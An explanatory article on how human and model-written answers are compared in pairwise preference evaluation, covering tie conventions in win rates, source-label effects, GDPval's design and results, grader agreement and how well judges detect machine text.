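# Human-written versus machine-written answers in pairwise preference evaluation: how judges treat the source

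## What is being compared, and in what ways can the source affect a verdict?

In pairwise preference evaluation, a judge reads two answers to the same task and decides which is better, and an evaluator adds up these verdicts over many tasks to measure the quality of the answers. In the comparisons covered here, one answer comes from a person and the other from a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, such as the models behind ChatGPT. The person, or the person's answer, is called the human comparator. Knowing or guessing who wrote an answer can also affect a judge's verdict, although readers usually take the result to be about the answers alone.

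Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) ran an early comparison of this kind in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. In one case, someone asked on AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer medical questions, about the risk of dying from a toothpick they had swallowed. A physician replied in a few lines that after some hours the toothpick had probably reached the intestines, that many people pass such things without trouble, and that a stomach ache would be a reason to go to an emergency room and mention the toothpick. The researchers put the same question into a fresh ChatGPT session and got a longer answer. It said the worry was natural, explained that wood is not toxic and that a short, dull toothpick is unlikely to do damage, named the symptoms that would call for a doctor, and ended with more reassurance. The researchers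 removed phrases that would reveal the chatbot, put the answers in random order and labelled them "response 1" and "response 2". Three health professionals read the question and both answers, and all three judged the chatbot's answer better.

Each of those three choices is a pairwise comparison, a judgement of which of two answers to the same task is better. Ayers and colleagues required judges to choose one answer. Other evaluators allow ties, and their instructions largely determine how often ties occur. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), which covers health chatbots in Hindi, Malayalam and Kannada, requires the judge to name a winner if one answer is "even slightly better overall". The judge can choose "Not sure" only when the two answers are essentially equal, or when both are empty or unintelligible, so a tie can mean that both answers are good or that both are useless.

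### Win rates and ties

The win rate is the share of comparisons that the model's answer wins. That sounds simple until ties come in. Suppose 100 verdicts go 45 to the model and 45 to the human comparator, with 10 ties. Writing W, T and L for the model's wins, ties and losses:

| Credit for a tie | Formula | Model's win rate | Human comparator's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | W / (W + T + L) | 45% | 45% |
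| Half a win | (W + T/2) / (W + T + L) | 50% | 50% |
| A full win | (W + T) / (W + T + L) | 55% | 55% |

All three conventions for counting ties are in current use. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI research agents by their benchmark scores, counts a tie as a win for neither side. *ORAV* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate video with sound, gives half credit for a tie, and its ties include cases where the judge gave conflicting verdicts in the two orders of presentation. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports a "win-tie rate", which gives full credit for ties. It takes this measure from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work.

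In the last column of the table, the two sides have identical records, yet a score of 45% makes the model look behind and a score of 55% makes it look ahead. A score of 50% marks equality only when ties earn half credit. If t is the share of ties, equal sides each score (1 − t)/2 when ties earn nothing and (1 + t)/2 when they earn a full win, so the score that marks equality depends on how many ties there are. A model with a win-tie rate of 52% and a tie share of 10% has won 42% of its comparisons and lost 48%.

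Some evaluators drop ties. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists this option, "forget", alongside giving the tie to both sides or splitting it. (The Bradley–Terry model estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom.) In the example above, dropping the ties leaves 45 wins out of 90, or 50%, the same as half credit gives. The two methods agree there because wins and losses are equal. With 50 wins, 10 ties and 40 losses, half credit gives 55% and dropping the ties gives 55.6%.

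### Who judges, and for what purpose

Evaluators use three kinds of judge. The first is lay annotators, who have no special training in the subject. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare reworded paragraphs, news summaries and persuasive texts. The second is domain experts, who work in the field the answers concern, like the health professionals in the toothpick case. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology*, Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues (2025) had eye doctors at three grades compare an AI system's answers with an ophthalmologist's, and their preferences varied with seniority.

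An LLM judge is a language model that an evaluator prompts to compare answers. The judge in *Joules-to-GDP*, for example, receives the task, a scoring guide, the source material and two pieces of work with their authors' identities masked. Using an LLM judge costs much less than an hour of an expert's time, but the two may reach different verdicts. In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), a test of an AI system that advises patients after they leave hospital, physicians and LLM judges ranked the same underlying models differently. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the judge.

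The purposes of comparison also vary. The best-known is measuring models against professionals, but evaluators also use blind comparison to check human-written data. For *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap*, physicians wrote the reference answers, and other physicians scored them alongside the models' answers without knowing who had written each one. If reviewers rate a model's answer above the reference, the reference is a doubtful standard for judging that model.

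Finally, developers collect people's choices between answers, known as preference data, and use them to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training adjusts a model towards the kind of answer people chose. Zhu and colleagues see a risk that, if people favour whatever they take for human writing, this training may steer models towards text that matches what people expect human writing to look like. The bias would then affect the trained model as well as the win rate.

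### Three routes from the source to the verdict

An answer's provenance, or true source, is the person or machine that wrote it. Judges cannot see provenance directly, but it can affect their verdict in three ways, all of which may occur in a single comparison.

The most obvious way the source can affect a verdict is through the text. People and models write differently, and a judge may prefer a chatbot's answer because it explains more or sounds kinder. That judge would choose the same answer no matter who wrote it.

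A judge can also guess the source from the text. A clinician who has read a lot of chatbot prose may recognise the even tone and careful reassurance, conclude that a machine wrote the answer, and mark it down (or up) for that reason. The inferred source is the judge's guess, which can be wrong.

A judge may also receive a source label, which is any statement about who or what wrote an answer, such as "written by a physician". The label may be false, and judges may still make their own guess about the source. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge fallacies in comments, weighed the stated source against their own ideas of how people and machines write. Some who had read that a human wrote the comments suspected AI because the prose was so polished. Others, who had read that AI wrote them, took typos and emotional language as signs of a human author.

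A blind test withholds the source label, so the label can't affect the verdict. The quality of the text and judges' recognition of its source still can, and the result doesn't separate their effects. If judges choose the model's answer in 60 of 100 blind comparisons without ties, there are at least three possible explanations. They may have considered only the text and found the model's somewhat better. Or the model's text may have been much better, enough to win 70% of the time on content alone, but judges recognised it in half the pairs and chose it in only 50% of those because they disliked machine authorship. The average of 70% and 50% is 60%. Or the texts may have been equally good, but judges recognised the model's answer in half the pairs and chose it in 70% of those because AI impressed them. With 50% in the remaining pairs, the average is again 60%.

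The blind win rate is *q* + *r* × *d*, where *q* is the win rate the text alone would produce, *r* is the share of pairs in which judges recognise the model's answer, and *d* is how much recognition changes the win rate in those pairs. A blind test measures only the total, not *q*, *r* or *d* separately.

Asking judges to guess the source helps to estimate *r*. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked diabetes specialists to guess the source of the unlabelled answers they were scoring. The specialists mostly guessed right, and Guo and colleagues accept that perceptual bias "cannot be excluded". Their caution seems correct, because *d* is still unknown when *r* is high, and might be zero.

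Comparing judges who guessed the source correctly with judges who guessed wrong gives some evidence of whether assumed authorship affects preference, but the evidence is limited because the guesses are not randomly assigned. *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), an Australian survey, recorded which of two consultation summaries people preferred and which one they believed an AI had written. People chose the AI's summary more often whichever way they had guessed, and the paper interprets this to mean that quality and tone mattered more than assumed authorship. However, a person may credit a summary to a clinician because they like it, in which case the preference produces the guess.

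Rewriting the model's answer to hide its origin changes the answer being tested. Sevgi and colleagues had their system turn its bulleted output into prose that resembled a clinician's reasoning and left out explicit signs of AI. This presumably makes the source harder to recognize, but the bullets may have been part of what made the answer useful.

### Crossing true source with label

To measure the effect of a label, an evaluator has to vary it independently of the text. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) explain why for pictures of faces in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, and their reasoning also applies to text. An experiment that varies only the true source does not control what the viewer believes about it. An experiment that varies only the label, usually on entirely human-made material, cannot show whether human and machine products differ,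 and it includes no machine-made items labelled as human.

The two-by-two design does both at once. Some judges see the human's text with a human label, others the same text with an AI label, and the model's text likewise appears under each. Judges typically rate one answer at a time. Here are invented mean ratings on a scale of 0 to 100:

| | Label: human | Label: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written text | 64 | 56 |
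| Model-written text | 70 | 62 |

The 8-point difference across each row is the label effect, since the text stays the same. Down each column the label stays the same, so the 6-point difference in the model's favour is the source effect. A study with only true labels would have collected just two of these cells, 64 for the human and 62 for the model. Its results would have suggested that people write slightly better answers, but all four cells together show that the model's answers score higher under either label.

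The label could also affect one kind of text more than the other. If the model's text in the table fell to 50 under the AI label, the label effect would be 20 points for that text and 8 points for the human's, and the average of 14 would not be accurate for either.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, applied this design to a sample of the AskDocs answers that Ayers and colleagues had collected. Each participant read one question and one answer, and was told, truly or falsely, that a physician or a chatbot had written the answer. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, used the design to test how lay people and LLM judges rate health answers. They never showed a participant the same answer under both labels, since the participant might then notice the trick or remember the earlier rating.

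The design controls which label judges are given, but judges may not believe it. Ruben and colleagues kept only participants who could correctly name the stated author, which confirms that they took in the label but not that they believed it. If doubt is common, the measured label effect will be smaller than it would be if every judge believed the label. The source effect doesn't measure quality alone either, because some judges may recognize that a text labeled as human-written came from a machine.

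### Three conditions for a pair

A pairwise comparison puts both texts in front of the judge, so the labels come in pairs too. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used three conditions for this. In the blind condition judges see no source labels, in the open-label condition they see true ones, and in the counterfactual condition they see the labels swapped. The texts stay the same throughout. With invented win rates and no ties:

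| Condition | Heading on the model's answer | Heading on the human's answer | Model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | A or B | A or B | 52% |
| Open-label | AI | Human | 44% |
| Counterfactual | Human | AI | 60% |

The difference between the open-label and counterfactual conditions, 16 points here, is due to the labels alone, and Haverals and Martin use it as their measure of bias. It captures the effect of swapping labels that count against the model's answer for labels that count in its favour. Adding truthful labels where there were none has half that effect, a drop from 52% to 44%, so a reader who confuses the two will overstate the effect of disclosure by a factor of two. The average of the two labelled conditions is 52%, which estimates the source effect without the influence of labels, provided that labels have equally strong effects in both directions. Because every labelled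 pair has one "human" and one "AI" heading, the design cannot show whether judges reward "human" or punish "AI".

Blind conditions differ in how much they prompt judges to think about the source. Haverals and Martin assigned each participant to a single condition and did not mention AI to the blind group. Zhu and colleagues, who also used blind, correct and swapped labels, asked their blind group to guess which text was human and then to state a preference. Those judges were already thinking about authorship when they chose, so their guesses about the source may have influenced their verdicts more than in a plain blind test.

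Suppose the blind win rate in the table had been 44%, the same as under true labels. Judges might be indifferent to disclosure, or they might have already recognised the model's answer in every pair and so learned nothing new from the true labels. The counterfactual result helps to decide between these explanations. If the win rate rises to 60% under swapped labels, these judges do care about the source, and the blind figure may already include a penalty for it. This inference works only if judges believe the swapped labels, which is least likely where the model's writing is easiest to recognise.

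## How is a comparison between human and model answers set up?

Many comparisons between human and model answers have only a blind condition, with no swapped labels to check it against. How informative the win rate is then depends on which tasks the evaluator chose, whose work they used as the human answers, how many answers they took from the model and what they stripped from the files. OpenAI's GDPval is a useful example because its paper describes most of these decisions, including several that weaken its results.

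### Tasks and deliverables

Patwardhan and colleagues selected the nine sectors that each produce over 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they chose up to five occupations that had the highest total wages and consisted mainly of computer work. This gave them 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, concierges and private detectives.

They then recruited people from these occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write tasks based on work they had done. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable, the finished piece of work. In an example from a conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and a file of screenshots into a branded PDF guide to entering reservations. The full set has 1,320 tasks. OpenAI has published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five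 per occupation, and the paper's win rates come from this open set.

Every task went through at least three human reviews, with the writers revising it between them. The graders later rated 89% of the open tasks as well specified. A full specification matters because the person who wrote the request also supplied the human deliverable and knew things about the job that the request might leave out. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of giving less context by cutting the requests to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter requests. An evaluator who used such terse requests, and took the human answer from the person who wrote them, would give that person an advantage unrelated to skill.

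It is debatable how realistic GDPval's tasks are. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* says that experts devised them, whereas the tasks in the Remote Labor Index, another test of paid work, come from real projects. The GDPval paper describes its tasks as based on actual work product. These descriptions could both be true if the experts reconstructed past jobs, and contributors did replace confidential details with fictional data when reviewers found them.

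The researchers ran each of seven models three times on every task, and three different graders judged each result. Each model therefore had nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total. Running a model three times reduces the role of luck in its output, but all nine comparisons for a task use the same human deliverable. If the professional who wrote it did unusually poor work, all nine verdicts will reflect that.

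The nine verdicts on each task are therefore not independent. For a score near 50%, 1,980 independent verdicts would give a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points. If the verdicts on each task were perfectly correlated, they would be equivalent to only 220 independent verdicts, and the margin would be 6.6 points. The actual margin is somewhere between the two. Evaluators can estimate it by resampling whole tasks instead of single verdicts, as *MKA* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents on professional tasks, and *WorkFactory* (2026), a system for training such agents, do for their own results.

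### Graders and what they cost

GDPval's graders came from the same occupation as the task. Each grader read the request and reference files, ranked the unlabelled deliverables and explained the ranking in writing. A comparison took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes when the grader was new to the task. At one hour each, the 1,980 comparisons for a single model would take roughly 2,000 hours of expert time. OpenAI paid contributors at least $40 an hour, so grading one model would cost about $79,000 even at the lowest rate.

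These costs lead evaluators to look for a cheaper judge. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader on GPT-5, which receives the two deliverables, the request, the files and a scoring guide. They still recommend human experts and list the grader's limitations. It has no internet access and can run only Python, so they marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable. It also lacks some of the fonts that professionals used, so some human deliverables render differently for the grader than on an ordinary computer. This fault affects only the human side of the comparison and would be easy to mistake for a difference in quality.

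*EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed protocol for testing AI systems inside companies, combines the two kinds of judge. At least two practitioners grade each task in random order without seeing the source, and a third settles disagreements. To save money, an automated judge scores everything while people score a random subset, and the subset provides a correction:

estimate = judge's average over all outputs + average of (human score − judge's score) over the subset

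Suppose the judge passes 60% of 500 outputs. People check 50 of them and pass 52%, while the judge passed 58% of the same 50. Subtracting this 6-point difference from the judge's overall pass rate gives a corrected estimate of 54%. The correction removes the judge's systematic error relative to the people, however inaccurate the judge is. It does not remove the people's own errors, such as failing an output because they recognised it as a machine's work and disliked it.

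### The results so far

In the original 2025 results, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose deliverables graders rated as better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Later OpenAI models have scored much higher:

| Model | Date of result | Wins or ties | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 47.6% | Experts in the occupation |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 70.9% | "Expert human judges" |
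| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% | Not stated with the figure |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | Not stated with the figure |

The most recent score that OpenAI explicitly attributes to human judges is the 70.9% in *Introducing GPT-5.2*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* and *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) also report scores under the heading "wins or ties", but don't attribute them to human judges. The 12-point rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 could be due entirely to a better model, but readers can't rule out that the judge changed too, which would make the rise harder to interpret.

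All four figures count a tie as a full win for the model, so a score of 50% does not mean the model and the professionals did equally well. The professionals were ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 even on this count, because they won 52.4% of comparisons outright, more than the model's wins and ties together. (The October 2025 version of the paper described the model's share of wins and ties as "just over half", which Patwardhan and colleagues later corrected to "just under half".) Against GPT-5.2 Thinking, the professionals won 29.1% outright, so the model was ahead unless more than 41.8% of comparisons were ties. That seems unlikely, although the headline figure alone does not rule it out. According to Epoch AI, GDPval's public leaderboard gives both the wins and the wins plus ties, and the difference is the share of ties.

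OpenAI's more recent announcements do not continue the series. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a score of 1,747.8 on GDPval-AA v2, which sounds like a new version of the same measurement but is something else. GDPval-AA ranks models by Elo score, a system from chess that turns the results of many contests into one number per competitor. Only the difference between two scores has a meaning:

expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's Elo − A's Elo) / 400))

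The table in the same announcement gives GPT-5.5 a score of 1,493.7, which is 254 points below GPT-5.6 Sol's. That gap implies that GPT-5.6 Sol would beat GPT-5.5 about 81% of the time, counting ties as half a win. It doesn't show how often either model would beat a professional unless human deliverables are among the competitors. The table of professional-work results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has no GDPval row of either kind.

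This may be a natural development for a test on which models have overtaken people. Patwardhan and colleagues had already suggested that stronger models could replace the human baseline over time, so that the win rate would never reach a ceiling. But the newest scores no longer measure how models compare with people, which is what the test was known for.

### How often graders agree

A win rate averages over graders who often disagree, so GDPval also measures how closely two graders agree. It codes a verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two people judging the same pair of deliverables is 1 − |H1 − H2|, where H1 and H2 are their verdicts. Agreement is 1 for identical verdicts, 0 for opposite preferences and 0.5 when only one grader calls a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues average this over all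 pairs of graders for each model output, and then over outputs.

By this measure, human graders had 70.8% agreement with one another, and the automated grader had 65.7% agreement with them. The paper describes the automated grader as within 5% of human agreement. Both figures look less impressive when compared with the agreement expected from guessing.

Suppose two graders choose their verdicts at random. If they never call a tie, they choose the same side half the time and score 50%. If they give each of the three verdicts equally often, there are nine equally likely combinations. Three are exact matches, which score 1 each; four pair a tie with a preference, which score 0.5 each; and two are opposite preferences, which score 0. The average is 5/9, or 55.6%. More generally, if graders call a tie with probability *t* and split their other verdicts evenly, their average score is (1 + *t*²)/2.

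Human graders' agreement was 15 to 21 points above guessing, and perfect agreement would be 44 to 50 points above it. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a chance-corrected agreement of 0.34 to 0.42. The automated grader's chance-corrected agreement is 0.23 to 0.31, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the human figure, which is a larger shortfall than "within 5%" suggests.

Even this is probably generous, because it assumes that the two sides win equally often. When one side nearly always wins, graders often agree by chance. In the paper, GPT-4o, an older model, has a win rate of 12.5%. Leaving ties aside, two graders who each picked GPT-4o at random 12.5% of the time would agree in 78% of all cases (1 − 2 × 0.125 × 0.875), more than real graders did on average. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models. They say this is because graders can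 more easily tell such work from a professional's and are less likely to choose it. But some of the effect would appear even if graders chose at random at each model's win rate.

The usual correction for chance is Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and related statistics less directly applicable because their verdicts are ordered, with a tie between the two preferences. But weighted forms of kappa exist for ordered verdicts, so the ordering is not a strong reason to omit a correction for chance. *MKA* uses GDPval's agreement measure and also reports kappa. Its graders check whether a deliverable passes separate criteria. The human experts and the automated grader each pass about 70% of the criteria, so they would agree on 57.6% by chance. The kappa between them is 0.911.

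That agreement is far higher than GDPval's, mostly because the graders had a different task. *MKA*'s experts judged whether a computed value was right or a required field was present, and they were nearly unanimous on such points. GDPval's graders judge which of two pieces of work is better, and competent people can weigh accuracy, completeness and presentation differently. Low agreement on that question makes any single verdict weak evidence, though the average verdict can still be right. *EnterpriseVal*'s rule is to use a measure for decisions only if kappa reaches 0.6, and otherwise to have the evaluator rewrite the scoring guide. GDPval's human graders would probably miss that threshold.

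Other experts re-examined GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the professional's in GDPval. In about 23% of ratings, they thought the model's work was better. In about 29%, they called it bad or catastrophic (roughly 3% catastrophic), and in most of the rest they called it acceptable but weaker than the human's. A loss in GDPval therefore often means that the model's work was usable but the professional's was better. However, the answer options referred to "the model completion", so these experts may have known whose work they were rating.

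*Joules-to-GDP*, which reuses GDPval's tasks with an LLM judge, compared that judge with human experts on 32 comparisons. They agreed on 23 (71.9%) when both wins and ties counted as success. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 84%, so the result is weak evidence on whether the judge can replace the experts.

### What GDPval did to hide the source

GDPval's graders saw no source labels, and the researchers removed model names from the filenames. They left each deliverable's style and content unchanged so that graders would judge what the model had produced. Patwardhan and colleagues accept in a footnote that experts may still have been able to infer a deliverable's source. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

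The paper also describes faults that could have revealed which answers came from a model. Black squares appeared in over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 generated, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. Files promised in Grok's and Gemini's responses were often missing. A grader who saw such faults several times might well start to associate them with AI. But a client would also mind these faults, so fixing them to keep graders blind to the source would hide part of the difference in quality.

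One GDPval experiment shows how hard it is to separate the quality of the work from the effect of recognizing its source. The researchers gave GPT-5 a long instruction to check its work, convert documents to images and inspect them, avoid emojis and unusual characters, and keep its covering text to four sentences. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 points. The gain could come from better work (a higher *q*), which is the obvious reading and the paper's. The instruction also removed several things that mark a text as machine-made, so the gain could instead come from less frequent recognition (a lower *r*), if recognition was hurting the model. Graders' guesses about the source would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper reports none.

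*Joules-to-GDP* passes both deliverables through the same software, which extracts their content and produces images of them. This keeps filenames and hidden file data from revealing the source, but leaves the wording unchanged. The paper also balances which deliverable comes first. *WorkFactory* instructs its LLM judge not to infer identity "from style, filenames, metadata, or self-description". This instruction is easy to add, but the verdicts don't show whether the judge followed it.

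*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), a collection of critiques of philosophical positions with expert ratings, describes its raters as "procedurally blind", a phrase that fits the usual situation. The screen did not show them who had written a critique, but it was often obvious to them that an LLM had.

### Why file type matters

GDPval's overall win rate combines spreadsheets, slides, documents and plain text, and the models did very differently on them. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) read these win rates off a chart in the paper, without stating whether they include ties:

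| File type | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
| PDF | 46% | Not given |
| Excel | 45% | 36% |
| PowerPoint | 48% | Not given |
| Other | 50% | 49% |

Claude Opus 4.1 won about three times as often with a PDF as with plain text. PDF, Excel and "other" files make up over 80% of the deliverables, so they largely determine the overall score of 47.6%. That score is therefore quite misleading as a measure of how a model's emails or written advice compare with a professional's.

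The Decoder suspects that graders gave models credit for neat formatting even where the content was no better. This fits the paper's remark that Claude did especially well on aesthetics. But the tasks that call for plain text also come from different occupations and may suit models less. A model's habits of phrasing may also be more noticeable in plain text, where graders have only the wording to look at. Having graders compare the same content as plain text and as a formatted document would help decide between these explanations.

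Patwardhan and colleagues found that models' win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional under two hours and declined steadily on longer ones. A benchmark of short questions will therefore tend to make models look better than one of long assignments would, even if the human writers are equally skilled.

### Whose work stands for the human side

A claim that a model's answers are better than a human's is hard to interpret without knowing which human wrote the comparison answers. The gap between two human comparators can be larger than the gap between two generations of models, and evaluators have chosen very different comparators. In the toothpick case, the comparator was a physician replying to a stranger on a public forum. GDPval used professionals whom OpenAI had selected and paid. OpenAI accepted about 10% of applicants, required at least four years in the occupation, and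 put them through an interview, a background check, training and a quiz.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Nisan Stiennon, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI compared model-written summaries of Reddit posts with the posters' own summaries. Raters preferred the summaries of a fairly small model trained on people's choices to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. However, Reddit users put little effort into adding a line to a long post, and the human summaries were also shorter. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that, after adjusting for length, raters would still prefer the summaries of a larger version of their trained model about 65% of the time.

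In a widely used collection of news articles with human-written reference summaries, they also found that raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary. Human text is therefore not always a good standard, and beating a reference like this doesn't show that a model can summarise well.

Reiichiro Nakano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues compared answers from WebGPT, a 2021 system that searched the web to answer questions, with two sets of human answers. For the first set, they had people research answers in the same text-based browser that the model used, and raters preferred the best model's answers 56% of the time. The second set was the highest-voted answers on Reddit, and raters preferred the model's answers 69% of the time. These figures do not list ties separately. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed citations from the model's answers, since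 Reddit answers rarely have them, and hired new raters who had not read their detailed instructions. The size of the model's lead over humans therefore depended on which human answers were used and how the raters judged them.

WebGPT's best model also had the advantage of more attempts. It wrote 64 answers to each question, and a second model, trained to predict people's preferences, chose one of them, whereas each demonstrator wrote only one. Suppose a model and a person are equally good, so that any answer from either is equally likely to be the best of a set. If the model writes *N* answers and a perfect selector picks the best, the model wins with probability *N*/(*N* + 1), which is 80% for four answers and 98.5% for 64. Real selectors are much less reliable, as the 56% shows, but selection still favors the model. The highest-voted Reddit answer has a similar advantage, because readers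 chose it from several.

Whether this is unfair depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to use a system that always generates 64 answers wants to know how that system performs, but someone asking whether models write as well as people wants the same number of attempts from each. GDPval's headline results avoid this problem because they average over three model outputs without picking the best. In a separate experiment, the researchers picked the best of four outputs, using GPT-5 as the judge.

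Time and pay can also affect the quality of the human answers. The professionals in GDPval estimated that the open tasks took them 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours) on average, although another table in the paper gives a mean of 9.5 hours and a median of 5. OpenAI sometimes paid bonuses for working faster, subject to quality checks. These bonuses may have made some human deliverables a little worse than the same person's normal work for a client, while the repeated reviews may have made others better. The paper gives no way to estimate the net effect.

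In 2025 Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in published evaluations of AI models and proposed a checklist for reporting them. The checklist includes defining the population the human comparators represent, explaining how they were recruited, trained and paid, and giving people and models comparable conditions. GDPval's appendix covers many of these items, including weaknesses in the setup. The researchers collected no demographic information beyond region and work experience, they did not randomise the order of tasks, and people and models worked through different interfaces. The appendix does not specify whether the professionals could use AI.

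### When the human answer is partly a machine's

That omission matters because a person paid to write an answer can now ask a model to write it. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. They used keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise ChatGPT's summaries to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used an LLM. The experiment was small and covered a single task that suits a chatbot unusually well, so the range is a poor guide to other kinds of work.

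Later estimates are not much lower. In a follow-up study of summarisation, Veselovsky and colleagues put the share at around 30% when workers were told nothing about AI. Asking workers not to use it and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero reported in 2025 that 34% of participants recruited through an online research platform said they had used an LLM to help answer open-ended survey questions. Self-reports probably miss some people who don't want to admit using one.

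Expertise does not seem to solve the problem. In November 2025 Pangram, which sells AI-text detection software, estimated that 21% of the peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, were entirely AI-generated. The estimate depends on the accuracy of Pangram's detector, and reviewing, unlike GDPval's tasks, is unpaid work with a deadline. But these reviewers were researchers in the field, and most GDPval tasks are the kind of computer work for which professionals now use AI every day.

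The effect on a win rate depends on how people use the help. Suppose a share *a* of the "human" answers are really a model's, as good as those of the model under test, so that each side wins half of those comparisons. If *w* is the model's win rate against people working alone, the observed rate is

(1 − *a*) × *w* + *a* × 50%

With *w* at 70% and *a* at one-third, the observed rate is 63%. With *w* at 30%, it is 37%. Undisclosed AI text moves the observed rate towards 50%, making the two sides look more alike than they are. If professionals instead use AI for a first draft and then improve it, their answers may be better than either could produce alone, which would lower the model's win rate below its rate against unaided people.

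Undisclosed help from a model also means that some answers labeled as human were written partly or wholly by a machine. A judge who correctly identifies such an answer as machine-written is marked wrong, so judges appear worse at detection than they are. A measured preference for human writing would also partly be a preference for one machine's text over another's.

An evaluator can avoid this by using answers from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, but a model may have seen those during training. Supervised writing sessions are more reliable but cost more. Forbidding AI also has a drawback. In the follow-up study, workers who were asked not to use an LLM wrote summaries with fewer of the keywords that carried essential information. If accountants now normally work with AI, comparing a model with an accountant who works without it is unrealistic, and a test of whether the model could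 replace current practice should let the accountant use the usual tools. The evaluator then needs to report which tools people used and how, because "human-written" no longer describes their answers well enough.

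## Can judges tell which answer a machine wrote?

A comparison without source labels is blind only if judges can't work out the source from the text. Researchers have often tested this by showing people texts and asking who wrote them. Most groups do little better than guessing, but a few people are right nearly every time, which can't be seen in an average over all judges.

### Two ways to measure detection

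In most studies, a judge reads one text at a time and labels it human or machine. The hit rate is the share of machine texts that the judge labels machine, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human texts that get the same label. Neither rate means much alone, since a judge who labels every text machine scores 100% on both.

The percentage of correct answers is a better measure, but it still mixes ability with a bias towards one answer. Georgeson, in *Sensitivity and Bias*, gives an invented example from medicine. Doctors detect 80% of tumours and raise false alarms on 20% of healthy scans, while a computer detects 98% and raises false alarms on 38%. Both are right 80% of the time, but the computer is better at telling the two kinds of scan apart and reports tumours more readily.

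Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates ability from leaning. Applied to authorship, it assumes that each text gives the judge an impression of how machine-like it is. These impressions vary from text to text along a bell curve, and the judge says "machine" when one passes some threshold, called the criterion. The measure of ability, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impression from machine texts and the average from human texts, in standard deviations:

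d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(75%) is 0.674. A judge with a d′ of 0 cannot tell the sources apart. Georgeson's doctors have a d′ of 1.68 and the computer has 2.36. If a judge becomes more suspicious, both rates rise, but d′ stays the same as long as the two bell curves are equally wide.

In the paired format the judge sees a human text and a machine text together and picks the one a person wrote. The formula is then

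d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct)

For a judge who is right in 75% of pairs, d′ is 1.414 × 0.674, or about 0.95. A judge with the same d′ who saw one text at a time would be right at most 68% of the time if humans had written half the texts.

The paired format is easier because the judge can compare two impressions. The machine text's impression is higher by d′ on average, and the difference between two independent impressions has a standard deviation of √2, so the judge is right with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. With a single text, the best criterion lies halfway between the two averages, and the judge is right with a lower probability, Φ(d′/2). As Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, the paired format also requires no criterion for how machine-like a text must be to count as machine-written, because the judge only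 has to decide which text seems more machine-like.

| d′ | Correct, one text at a time | Correct, in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55% | 57% |
| 0.95 | 68% | 75% |
| 2.00 | 84% | 92% |
| 3.30 | 95% | 99% |

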